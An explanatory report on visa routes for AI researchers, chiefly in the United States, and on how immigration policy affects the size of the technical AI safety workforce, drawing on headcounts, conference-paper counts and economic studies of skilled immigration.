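# Immigration policy for AI researchers and its effect on the supply of AI safety research

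## Visa routes for AI researchers and how the safety workforce is counted

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect or limit dangerous behaviour. It includes interpretability (the study of how trained models work internally), alignment training, and evaluations of what models can and will do. Only about 600 people worldwide did this research, according to a 2025 headcount. Much of the work happens in and around San Francisco and London, so people from elsewhere who want to join usually need a visa first. Immigration law determines which of them may study, train and work near the main laboratories, and for how long. Whether it changes the total number of safety researchers by much, and in which direction, is open to dispute.

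The United States matters most here because it has most of the leading AI companies and relies heavily on foreign scientists. More than 40% of people in the country with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) were born abroad, according to *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026). That figure covers all STEM fields, of which AI safety is a very small part.

### From a foreign degree to a safety job in the United States

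An American computer science graduate who hopes to do safety research in California needs a place on a doctoral programme, probably an internship or two, and a job offer. A graduate of an Indian university with the same plan needs all of these and, as O'Brien points out, the US government's specific approval at each stage.

A foreign doctoral student can enter on an F-1 visa, which is for full-time academic study. Students apply for it themselves once a university has admitted them. The F-1 has no annual cap, and it ties the student to a school, not to an employer. It also has no fixed end date. Under "duration of status", students may stay for as long as they keep to the visa's conditions, which for a doctorate can mean five years or more. That system survived a challenge in November 2026, when a federal court threw out a four-year limit (Rahman, 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa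 Limit on Foreign Students*). Some doctoral students come instead on a J-1, an exchange visa that also serves visiting researchers and some fellowships. Certain J-1 holders must spend two years back home before they can move to an H-1B or a green card.

To take an internship during her degree, perhaps at an AI company, she needs Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which an official at her own university grants. She needs no separate work permit from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the federal agency that decides most immigration applications, according to *Curricular Practical Training*, a guidance page from the government's student visa programme (SEVP). The internship must be an integral part of an established curriculum, so a summer research programme that her department does not recognise would have trouble qualifying. She must normally have completed a full academic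 year first, under the rules reproduced in Marquette University's *Practical Training (OPT & CPT) Federal Regulations*. CPT has no cap, and each authorisation covers one named employer for set dates. Ohio State University warns its students that anyone who uses 12 months or more of full-time CPT loses eligibility for Optional Practical Training (OPT), the next work permission in the sequence.

That next permission is Optional Practical Training (OPT), the American version of a post-study work permit. She applies to USCIS herself, with her university's approval. Her job must relate directly to her field of study, and the basic period is 12 months, which STEM graduates can extend to 36. There is no cap on how many people can receive OPT. She can use it once at each degree level, with at most two STEM extensions (Congressional Research Service, *Optional Practical Training (OPT) for Foreign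 Students in the United States*, 2025). Within her field she may work for any US employer, according to the American Council on Education (2025), a universities' association. This makes OPT the least restrictive American work permission. The STEM extension is a little more restrictive, since the employer must file a training plan, use the government's electronic system for checking the right to work, and attest that she is not replacing an American. Somebody living on a personal research grant, with no employer to meet these requirements, would find the extension hard to get.

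About 419,000 people were authorised to work under OPT at some point in 2024, up from about 155,000 in 2007, and 31% of the 2024 group had studied computer science. A federal appeals court upheld the programme in 2022, but because it rests on regulation rather than its own statute, a president can change it without Congress. George W. Bush's administration lengthened it for STEM graduates in 2008, and Barack Obama's lengthened it again in 2016. Donald Trump's administration proposed heavy fees on it in October 2026.

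When a researcher's OPT runs out, her usual next step is the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. Unlike with OPT, she cannot apply for herself. Her employer first declares to the Department of Labor that it will pay her at least the prevailing wage for the occupation, and then petitions USCIS for her by name. The Congressional Research Service's *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025) gives the term as three years, renewable for another three, with further extensions for some people who have a green-card application pending. The visa ties her to the employer that petitioned, so she may not take pay from anyone else, as Dartmouth warns its own staff. Changing employers does not restart the six-year limit.

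Many plans to work in the US on an H-1B fail because of the visa's annual cap. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Employers routinely ask for more, so USCIS has held a lottery since the mid-2000s. For most of that time it was purely random, and Peak and O'Brien (2025), in *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee rule*, put the share of applicants who won at about 20% a year. Three years of OPT therefore matter a good deal to a graduate, because they can allow three attempts. If the odds were 20% in every draw, three attempts would give a 49% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.8³). The odds have varied from year to year, but extra attempts improve the chance of winning whatever the odds.

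The student route is a main source of H-1B workers, but estimates of its share differ. O'Brien writes that recent graduates on OPT account for the bulk of H-1B applications. Congressional Research Service figures suggest a smaller share among approvals. About half of the petitions approved for initial employment were for people already in the country on another status, and 72% of those people had been students or students' dependants, which comes to roughly 36% of the total. The two statements can both be true, because one covers applications and the other covers approvals, which include employers outside the lottery.

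Universities, government research bodies and qualifying non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can sponsor an H-1B worker at any time of year without going through the lottery. In fiscal year 2023 USCIS approved about 386,000 petitions, and 31% of them, or some 120,000, were for new employment. Cap-exempt employers presumably explain most of the difference between that figure and the cap of 85,000. A university group studying deceptive behaviour in language models can promise our researcher a visa if she meets the criteria, while a company doing the same research can promise only to enter her in the lottery. A non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, has to show that it qualifies as a research organisation before it can make the same promise as the university.

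If she loses the lottery, her main alternative is the O-1, a visa for people who can document extraordinary ability. It has no cap or lottery, according to Stay After Grad's *O-1A*, an anonymous guide for foreign graduates. She must belong to the "small percentage who have risen to the very top" of her field. Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status* lists the accepted kinds of evidence, which include judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance backed by expert letters, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and unusually high pay. A researcher some years past her doctorate may have enough evidence, but a new graduate with two good papers probably doesn't. The visa initially lasts up to three years, and she can then extend it a year at a time. Northwestern University tells its departments that there is no limit on the number of extensions and that the Department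 of Labor plays no part. She would still depend on an employer or agent to file the petition, and she may do only the job described in it.

The sequence ends with the green card, which grants permanent residence. It does not expire in the way a work visa does, and she can work for anyone, start an organisation or live on a grant. In most cases an employer sponsors her, though people of extraordinary ability can petition for themselves under one category. The United States gives about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and this total includes the workers' family members, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Employment-Based Immigration Policy* (2024) explains. It divides them among five preference categories and limits each country of birth to 7% of the worldwide level, a ceiling described in the Congressional Research Service's *Numerical Limits on Permanent Employment-Based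 Immigration*. With 140,000 places, India and Iceland each have a ceiling of 9,800 before any unused places are redistributed. People born in India received 72% of H-1B approvals in fiscal year 2023, so they face a queue for green cards.

Neufeld (2025), writing for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, argues that long waits in the queue leave skilled immigrants "professionally immobilized" in the years when they might do their best work, and that universities become a "default sanctuary" because they can sponsor them outside the lottery. The argument concerns skilled immigrants in general. If it also holds for AI safety researchers, visa rules would influence which kind of institution they choose as well as which country, favouring academia over start-ups and the laboratories that train the largest models.

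### Points-based systems and talent visas

Nearly every American work route requires an employer to sponsor a particular person. In a points-based system, the government chooses instead. Officials score applicants on factors such as age, education, language and work experience, then either admit everyone above a pass mark or rank the applicants and invite those at the top. Canada introduced the first such system in 1967, and Australia has long used one too. A job offer may add points, but a pure points system doesn't require one, and successful applicants often get permanent residence at once. They can then join a three-person non-profit or work alone on a grant. The weakness is that the score doesn't reflect an applicant's research. Two 27-year-old computer scientists with doctorates and good English get the same score, even if only one has ever published on AI safety. Britain also describes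 its Skilled Worker visa as points-based, but every applicant needs a job offer from a licensed sponsor.

A talent visa is granted on the basis of a person's record or promise, as judged by experts. Under Britain's Global Talent visa, for example, a body such as the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, reviews the applicant's work and decides whether to endorse her as a leader or potential leader in her field. She needs no job offer, and once in the country she can change employers or work for herself. The American O-1 requires similar evidence, but it also requires a petitioner and has no separate track for promise. The lack of that track matters more for AI safety than for older sciences, because the field and many of its researchers are young. Applicants for talent visas also depend on the discretion of assessors, who may not recognise a new subject or work published as a blog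 post.

### How many people do technical AI safety research

Estimating how any of these rules affects the number of AI safety researchers requires a count of those researchers, which official statistics don't provide. The H-1B data, for instance, put two thirds of approved workers under "computer-related occupations", a category many times larger than the whole AI safety field that doesn't list safety researchers separately.

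The figure of about 600 comes from an unofficial count in September 2025. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations doing technical safety research, then estimated the full-time equivalents at each one from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. (A full-time equivalent is one person working full time, or two working half time.) The compiler describes the last step for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The first version gave 620 people at 68 active organisations, and a corrected one gives 604 at 67. An earlier count by the same person gave about 300 in 2022. A further 500 people work on AI policy, governance and advocacy, but this report defines the safety workforce as the number of people doing technical AI safety research, in full-time equivalents, so it excludes them.

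More than half of the 70 organisations on the original list have five people or fewer. Some of these are professors' groups, whose universities handle sponsorship, but others are independent and would have to learn the H-1B procedure for a single hire. The largest organisation, Britain's AI Security Institute, is a government body with 50 people.

The count is almost certainly too low. It covers people at organisations that present themselves as doing safety work, so it leaves out many academics who do the same research under another name. One reader who works in academic safety research thought this undercounting outweighed any overcounting of support staff, and noted that several Chinese groups were missing. The reader's own organisation, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, was listed with 10 people when the true figure was nearer 18. The figures of 40 for Anthropic, 30 for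 Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI are also doubtful, because they don't account for staff who spend part of their time on safety research. Another reader observed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the real number for 2025 would be 50% to 100% above the present count, or between 900 and 1,200.

Growth is even harder to measure. The compiler fitted a curve that rises by 21% a year, but the model assumes every organisation has been its present size since it was founded, so DeepMind already has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early counts and makes growth look slower than it was. The doubling since 2022 overstates growth, because the newer list includes organisations that the older one missed. No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist. Extrapolating at 21% a year would give about 730.

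Research papers give a very different picture. A 2026 project used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
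| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The project also searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. Papers by authors with no visible link to these groups accounted for 800 (85%) of the 945-paper increase in the annual total. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, which barely changes the result.

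The headcount and the paper count measure different things, so together they do not show that the safety workforce has grown a hundredfold. The headcount covers posts at named organisations, regardless of what their holders publish. The paper count includes work by anyone, such as a doctoral student who writes one paper on interpretability and then goes into finance. It also does not give the number of researchers, since one person can appear on six papers and one paper can have ten authors. The two counts also define safety research differently. A quarter of the safety papers since 2019 are on adversarial robustness or red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their faults, and many of their authors might not call themselves safety researchers. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, accounts for only nine conference papers in eight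 years, although Redwood Research has about ten staff devoted to it. Much of that work appears in reports and blog posts, which the paper count leaves out.

The gap between the two counts matters for immigration policy because the people in each tend to rely on different visa routes. People in the headcount mostly hold jobs, so the H-1B, the O-1 and the green card are most relevant to them. Many of the researchers contributing to the growth in papers are probably at universities, where the student visa, OPT and cap-exempt sponsorship matter more. A change to student visas could therefore have a large effect on the number of safety papers but, for some years, little effect on the number of people employed at safety organisations. Neither count records nationality or visa status, so this effect cannot be measured directly from either.

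### One country's supply and the world's

The number of safety researchers in the United States and the number in the world can change independently, but people often confuse the two when arguing about visas. If the United States refuses our researcher a visa just as she is about to take a safety job in California, the effect on each number depends on what she does next and on who, if anyone, takes the job. The table compares each outcome with the case in which she gets the visa.

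| After the refusal | US safety workforce | World safety workforce |
|---|---|---|
| She does safety research in London; the US job stays empty | −1 | 0 |
| She leaves the field; the US job stays empty | −1 | −1 |
| She leaves the field; a newcomer to safety research takes the US job | 0 | 0 |
| She does safety research in London; a newcomer takes the US job | 0 | +1 |

Her move to London is an example of diversion, in which one country refuses or deters a person who then does the same work in another. The newcomer who takes her job is an example of replacement. Leaving the field might mean ordinary software work or capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. The table does not distinguish between the two, though they may affect AI risk differently.

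The last row supports refusing visas only if London had an extra job for her. If she takes a post that another safety researcher would have filled, and that person then leaves the field, the gain disappears. Diverting many researchers requires employers elsewhere with the money and openings to hire them. Britain has some such employers. The AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, all have their headquarters in London and together account for 99 of the people on the 2025 list, about a sixth of the total. Most countries have no comparable group of employers.

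Counting researchers also assumes that they do equally good work wherever they live. O'Brien cites research finding that immigrant scientists in the United States are far more productive than those who migrate to other countries. Part of the gap may exist because the United States attracts stronger candidates, and the finding is about scientists in general. But if some of it comes from better colleagues and equipment, a safety researcher who moves from California to London will produce somewhat less research, though the worldwide count of safety researchers stays the same.

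## The case that open visa routes enlarge the safety workforce

The argument that easier visas produce more safety researchers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the world's AI talent is born outside the countries that have the main laboratories.
2. People do more and better research once they move to those countries.
3. Some fixed share of AI researchers turns to safety.
4. Therefore each visa barrier that a government removes adds safety researchers.

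Few people defend the whole argument that open visa routes enlarge the safety workforce, but several groups defend parts of it, mostly for reasons unconnected with safety. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that the United States depends on foreign AI talent and that visa rules keep some of it away. The opening line of IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) gives the aim as "US AI dominance". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes a similar case so that America can remain the world leader in AI. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019), also from CSET, calls the country's pull on foreign talent a national security advantage. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) also bases its case on American leadership. *Identification and Development of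 AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) comes closest to safety, noting that neuroscientists do important work in interpretability and that discussions of AI talent neglect them, though its aim is still American dominance.

The claim that moving abroad makes people more productive comes mainly from economists interested in science worldwide. Philanthropic funders act on something like the conclusion that open visa routes enlarge the safety workforce, but they class their grants as innovation policy. Neither group defends the premise that a fixed share of researchers goes into safety.

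### Where AI researchers in the United States come from

There is good evidence on where researchers come from, at least for the United States. American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information science in 2024, and 57.7% went to people on temporary visas, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal government's science statistics centre. Excluding graduates of unknown citizenship, the share is 61%, compared with 38% for science and engineering as a whole on the same basis. Computing therefore relies on foreign students much more than science in general does.

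The best-known figures on working researchers come from a sample of 675 people with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports where they took their first degrees, as a rough guide to where they came from.

| Group in the United States | Date | Meaning of "foreign" | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
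| New doctorates in computer and information science | 2024 | On a temporary visa | 57.7% | NCSES |
| Doctoral students in computer science, information science and computer engineering | 2017 | Not a US resident for immigration purposes | 62% | Arnold and colleagues |
| Master's students in the same fields | 2017 | Not a US resident for immigration purposes | 70% | Arnold and colleagues |
| NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2019 | First degree from another country | 69% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
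| AI workforce | Late 2010s | Born abroad | More than half | CSET |

These measures define "foreign" differently. A researcher who left Shanghai at ten, got a green card and studied at Berkeley counts as foreign only in the last row. An American who earned an undergraduate degree at Oxford counts as foreign among the NeurIPS authors. The table also covers AI and computing in general, not safety research.

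The Computing Research Association's survey of North American computing departments recorded 29,071 international applications to doctoral programmes in 2025 and 6,419 domestic ones. One person can apply to many departments, so there were fewer applicants than applications, but the ratio of more than four to one suggests that these programmes could draw heavily on people who need visas.

The location of the main laboratories has changed. In 2019, 59% of the NeurIPS sample worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. When the study was repeated in 2022, the shares were 42% and 28%, and more researchers from China were choosing to stay there. Myers states that 72% of Chinese-educated AI researchers work in American institutions. That looks too high, since Sheehan and Zhuang put the share at 56% in 2019, before this shift. A growing share of the world's AI researchers can therefore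 now join a leading laboratory without an American visa.

### Immigrants' share of American innovation

Immigrants account for about a third of American innovation since 1990, according to a widely cited estimate in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2023). The estimate is based on patents and Social Security numbers. Americans usually get a number in childhood, and its first five digits indicate when it was issued, so someone who got one at 20 or later is very probably an immigrant. By this test, immigrants were 16% of US-based inventors between 1990 and 2016 and produced 23% of the patents.

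The rest of the estimate concerns immigrants' effect on their colleagues. Bernstein and colleagues looked at inventors who died at 60 or younger, and compared their co-inventors with those of similar inventors who had not died. The design is fairly convincing because such deaths usually have little to do with how the team's work is going. Co-inventors' patenting fell by about 17% after the death of an immigrant and 9% after the death of someone born in the United States.

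They then put these effects into a simple model of an inventor's output:

Y = A × (1 + N_US)^0.68 × (1 + N_imm)^1.00

Here A is the inventor's own productivity, N_US is the number of past co-authors born in the United States, and N_imm is the number of immigrant co-authors. US-born inventors produced 77% of all innovation. Setting N_imm to zero for each of them lowers this to 51% in the model, and the 26-point difference counts as immigrants' contribution. Immigrants themselves produced 23%, which drops to 10% in the model without their US-born co-authors. Immigrants' total contribution is therefore 26 plus 10, or 36%. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) reports that a later revision lowered this total to 32%.

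Bernstein and colleagues warn that their calculation divides up the innovation that took place and does not estimate what would have happened without immigrants, so it does not show that America would have invented a third less. The model assumes that US-born inventors without immigrant colleagues would not replace them. In practice they would find some replacements, and the data on deaths show a small effect of this kind. People whose immigrant co-author died gained, on average, 0.2 of a US-born co-author.

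The study also compares immigrants with Americans, so it cannot show whether the immigrants would have done less if they had stayed home. The effect on colleagues is its most useful finding for the openness argument. If safety research works the same way, a newcomer adds more than one person's output to the field, and the same would hold for capabilities research.

### The Olympiad medallists

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing whether migration makes people more productive. The study covers about 2,200 people who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. The researchers recorded where each medallist was working in 2016 and counted citations to their published mathematics. The regression adjusts for score, home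 country and year of competition, so it compares people who showed similar ability as teenagers.

Medallists who had moved to the United States had about 5.2 times as many citations as those who had stayed at home (e^1.65, from a coefficient of 1.65 on a logarithmic scale). The multiple was about 2.8 for migrants to Britain and 3.2 for migrants elsewhere. On these figures, medallists in the United States had nearly twice as many citations as those in Britain, though the British estimate is imprecise. According to the abstract of the published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), migrants to the United States were up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries. In the 2021 version, however, the figure of six refers to how likely migrants to the United States were to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, compared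 with people who stayed at home.

Migration may not cause the whole gap. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the medallists who moved may have been more talented or more driven in ways that an Olympiad score does not capture. They also could find a current job and location for only 55% of the medallists, and they counted everyone else as having stayed at home. Because mathematicians who publish are easy to find online, the missing 45% probably include many people who left mathematics, and counting them as stayers would make the gap look larger than it is.

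In a 2021 article for the IMF, members of the same team wrote that participants from low-income countries go on to publish 34% less mathematics than equally talented participants from high-income countries. Some benefit from moving therefore seems likely, even if the true multiple is well below five. All of this evidence concerns mathematicians, and most of it concerns careers that began before modern AI.

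In a 2019 survey of 610 Olympiad participants from the same project, 66% of those from developing countries would have liked to study in the United States as undergraduates, and 25% did. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that letting everyone who wanted to study there do so would raise the scientific output of each future cohort by 42%, revised to "up to 50%" in the published version. They assumed that migration causes the whole productivity gap.

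The barrier is mostly money. Among participants from developing countries, 57% said tuition or living costs were a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only 11% to 15% of participants, from rich and poor countries alike, said the same of the immigration climate. Removing a visa barrier could therefore attract few of these students. Visa problems may affect working researchers more. Kraus cites a 2021 survey in which 69% of AI researchers based in the United States said that visa and immigration problems seriously hampered good AI research there.

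### Does a fixed share turn to safety?

Even if people gain a great deal by moving, the argument depends on some of them working on safety. No study has yet shown that the share who do so stays the same when admissions change, and past trends give little reason to expect it to. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, far more than any change in admissions, so something else changed the share and could change it again.

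A constant share would also help the argument less than it seems to. Suppose that a reform admits n more AI researchers to the United States, where a share s of them turn to safety. Had the government refused them, a fraction p would have done AI research elsewhere, and a share h of that group would have turned to safety there. If nobody takes the place of anyone else, the gains are:

- US safety workforce: n × s
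- World safety workforce: n × (s − p × h)

If 1,000 AI researchers move to the United States, and 2% of AI researchers everywhere work on safety (figures chosen only for illustration), the United States gains 20 safety researchers. The world gains none if all 1,000 would have done AI research anyway, and 10 if half would have left AI. The global effect is therefore large only if many people leave AI when they are refused visas, or if the share working on safety is higher in the United States than where they would otherwise live. The second condition is plausible for most countries, because safety employers cluster around San Francisco and London, but much less plausible for people who would otherwise live in London.

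The share of immigrants who turn to safety probably also depends on whom a reform admits. Many of IFP's proposals would help company founders, and there is no reason to think founders turn to safety as often as doctoral students do. Employers matter as well. All 11 researchers Meta first named to its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). Meta had hired them to build more powerful AI.

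A researcher could test the premise by counting how many winners and losers of the H-1B lottery went into safety, but the small size of the field would make this difficult. If 2% of each group went into safety, 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers would each include about 20 safety researchers, too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

### Helping people use existing visas

A programme that helps only people who already do safety research, or have a job offer in it, avoids much of this difficulty, because the case for it does not depend on what share of AI researchers will choose the field.

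The Talent Mobility Fund, also called the Fund for Global Talent Mobility, is equipped to help enlarge the safety workforce, though it serves skilled migrants in general. It was founded on the idea that philanthropy can help more people use existing visas without waiting for Congress to create new ones. Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer, leads the fund and makes grants to organisations that promote routes such as the O-1 and the J-1. The fund received $900,000 in October 2023 (Good Ventures, *Fund for Global Talent Mobility*, 2023) and $1.1 million in November 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *Fund for Global Talent Mobility*, 2024). A further $777,700 went towards a national help desk for international students (Good Ventures, *Talent Mobility Fund*, 2025). Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety research, recommended all three grants, but it placed the first two under innovation policy and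 made the third through a fund for abundance and growth.

These routes seem to have room for more people. Arnold and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only a few hundred people with significant AI skills entered on the O-1 each year, compared with several thousand on the H-1B. Charitable help with visas probably adds little at a company like Google, which already has every reason to find visas for the people it wants. It could add more in safety research, where many organisations are tiny and may never have filed a petition. For them, a few hours with a good immigration lawyer could decide whether a researcher comes, at least if the researcher's record is strong enough for an O-1.

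### Keeping cautious states ahead

In 2017, proponents of strategic high-skill immigration argued that openness could make AI development safer regardless of how many safety researchers it added. They expected rivalry between the United States and China to grow, and thought the two would struggle to agree on limits to AI, partly because a country can hide AI development more easily than a nuclear test. As a fallback, they proposed that democracies attract the researchers needed for an AI race. They expected rivals to fall further behind as a result, which would put the leading country under less pressure and let it take more time over safe design. They also thought competing for researchers was less dangerous than competing in weapons, since a country can attract researchers by treating them well.

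The proponents themselves raised the objections that gathering talent in one place might speed up dangerous technology, make espionage easier, or train people who later take their skills home. One critic added that if a single state became dominant, nobody outside it could correct its abuses.

Two steps in the argument remain doubtful. One is that immigration will produce a long lead over China. Kraus, who favours openness, writes that China is already close behind. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most leading Chinese AI researchers in America had stayed, but Yang Zhilin went home after his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI. American start-ups now build products on its Kimi models.

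The other doubtful assumption is that the leading country will use its advantage to be cautious. IFP wants the Defense Department to seek out the world's best AI researchers, perhaps including people at Chinese laboratories who would be useful for defence. This is close to the recruitment envisaged in the 2017 argument, but none of IFP's 11 recommendations mentions AI safety.

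## The case for restricting entry or charging for it

People who want to restrict skilled immigration, or charge for it, rarely mention AI safety. They argue that foreign workers undercut Americans, that a lottery wastes scarce visas on people of ordinary ability, and that some visitors take American technology home. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) contains traces of all three arguments. This proclamation, which Donald Trump issued in September 2025, put a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions. Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026) reports that Trump renewed the charge a year later. An appeals court was blocking it in early December 2026.

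### Protecting American workers

Trump's main complaint is that employers have used the H-1B "to replace, rather than supplement, American workers" and to hold down wages. The proclamation singles out IT outsourcing firms, according to NAFSA, an association for international education. Some Democrats share the concern. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin first proposed a joint overhaul of the programme in 2007, and Bernie Sanders co-sponsored the latest version (Mullick, 2026, *H-1B visa program faces an uphill battle in the next Congress*).

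Joseph Edlow, the director of USCIS, has made a similar complaint about OPT, blaming work permits for foreign graduates for "depressing wages" (cited in Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025). Critics also point out that foreign students and their employers usually pay no Social Security or Medicare tax during a student's first five calendar years in the country, which saves the employer 7.65% of the student's salary. Doctoral graduates have often used up those five years before their OPT begins, so this tax break matters less for researchers than for people with master's degrees.

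The prevailing-wage rule does not stop employers from saving money by hiring H-1B workers, because the required wage depends on which of four skill levels a job falls into. A firm may legally hire an H-1B worker in place of someone at a higher level (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021, *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*). H-1B workers also find it hard to leave their employers, who therefore have less need to raise their pay. About 9% changed jobs in fiscal year 2024, compared with 20% to 25% of similarly educated workers (Borjas, 2026, *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*).

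Borjas, a Harvard economist, compared the salaries on H-1B petitions from 2021 to 2024 with those of Americans of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. The H-1B workers earned about 15% less. On an American salary of $125,000, this saves an employer $112,500 over the visa's six years. Other estimates he lists range from H-1B workers earning 40% less to earning slightly more. His own data leave out universities and other cap-exempt employers, where many safety researchers work.

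The H-1B lottery offers a better test of whether Americans lose jobs than lower pay does, because chance decides which firms get the workers they asked for. Doran and colleagues studied the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, when USCIS drew lots only among applications that arrived on the day the cap ran out. They matched the firms to tax records and patents. They estimated that each extra visa displaced about 1.5 other workers at the firm, and their other methods gave figures between 0.7 and 1.5. Winners did not grow faster or patent noticeably more than losers, though there was some evidence that winners' profits rose. Doran and colleagues conclude that firms could have found the same skills elsewhere. Most applications were for computing jobs, and the pay was closer to that of support technicians than to that of software engineers.

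Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, reached nearly the opposite result. They studied the April 2007 lottery, which had 123,480 applications for 65,000 visas. Each win raised a firm's employment by 0.83 workers, and the effect lasted at least five years. Most of the additional workers had no degree. Employment of American-born graduates rose by 0.1 per win, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data make a loss of more than 0.1 unlikely. However, young American graduates who had already been at the firm for some time earned 5% less and were more likely to leave.

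The later study probably deserves more weight because it covers about 20,000 firms, against 2,750 in the earlier one, and firms whose applications arrived on the last day may not be typical. Mahajan and colleagues had to estimate how many visas each firm had sought in 2007, because they had no list of the firms that lost the lottery. But they found much the same pattern in the 2020 lotteries, for which they had complete records.

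Neither study can detect effects on workers at other firms. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy*, looked for these effects by comparing whole industries after Congress temporarily raised the cap between 1999 and 2003, which added about 490,000 places. They found no sign that American-born engineers lost their jobs, as they explain in Freedom Frequency's *The H-1B Visa Isn’t Just Immigration Policy. It’s Technology Policy, Too* (2026). The engineers' pay fell modestly and recovered within a decade. Over that decade, graduates in other occupations in those industries gained about five times as much, in percentage terms, as the engineers lost. So restrictionists have a point about engineers' wages, at least for some years, but the evidence for large job losses is weak.

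*Immigrants in Finance*, a study of hedge funds that uses H-1B lotteries between 2008 and 2016, found the same split between technical staff and everyone else. Funds that won more visas advertised fewer American STEM jobs and more jobs outside STEM, economics and finance. Compared with a firm that won none of the visas it sought, a firm that won all of them advertised about 24% fewer STEM jobs and roughly seven times as many jobs in the other fields, though the margin of error on the second figure runs from under three times to nearly twenty. Miron (2026), in *Limits on High-Skilled Visas Harm Domestic, Non-STEM Workers*, used the finding to argue that visa limits hurt other Americans. The finding is weak evidence for or against displacement, since a fund that has just filled a technical post with an H-1B worker has one fewer to advertise. The study also counts every vacancy advertised in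 the United States as a job for domestic workers, whoever eventually fills it.

None of these studies covers AI safety, so applying them to the safety workforce requires inference. If safety employers resemble the firms in the study by Doran and colleagues, a job that a foreign researcher cannot take goes to someone else, and refusing her a visa does the field little harm. Small organisations seem less likely to find a replacement. Mahajan and colleagues found that firms with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker for each visa they won, which suggests that small firms that did not win a visa could not find a substitute. Many safety organisations are that small, so a restriction meant to open jobs for Americans might leave some posts at these organisations empty.

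### Selecting people by price or wage

A random lottery gives a brilliant researcher and a mediocre programmer the same chance of a visa. Some supporters of immigration dislike this as much as restrictionists do. The Institute for Progress, for example, criticizes random selection for failing to bring in the most skilled people and for exposing American workers to unnecessary competition. One remedy is to charge for entry, as the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1987. The argument is that if employers have to pay, visas will go to the workers they value most, without officials having to judge talent. Higher fees are also meant to discourage the weak applications that a lottery attracts (Hegarty and Mehra, 2026).

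The 2025 proclamation aims to charge for entry while still letting companies hire "the best of the best" (quoted in Milliken, 2025, *Policy primer*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, welcomed the idea in a joint television interview that September. Both run companies that could easily afford the charge. Altman said the country needed to attract the smartest people and that financial incentives seemed good to him. Huang said he was glad to see Trump's moves, and later suggested that $100,000 was probably a little too high but would at least deter abuse.

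Borjas has done the most to work out what a fee would do. In simplified form, an employer in his model hires an H-1B worker when:

6 × (W_US − W_H1B) + G > F

Here W_US is the yearly pay of a comparable American, W_H1B is the H-1B worker's pay, and F is the fee. G is whatever else the employer gains from the hire, such as higher productivity, and is negative if the hire brings extra costs. Borjas estimates that a fee of $97,000 to $154,000 would raise the most money for the government. The first draft, from February 2026, put the range at $118,000 to $264,000, so the estimate depends a good deal on the assumptions. In both versions, a fee makes the H-1B workforce more skilled. Demand might barely fall even if the fee exceeded $100,000, because so many employers want visas.

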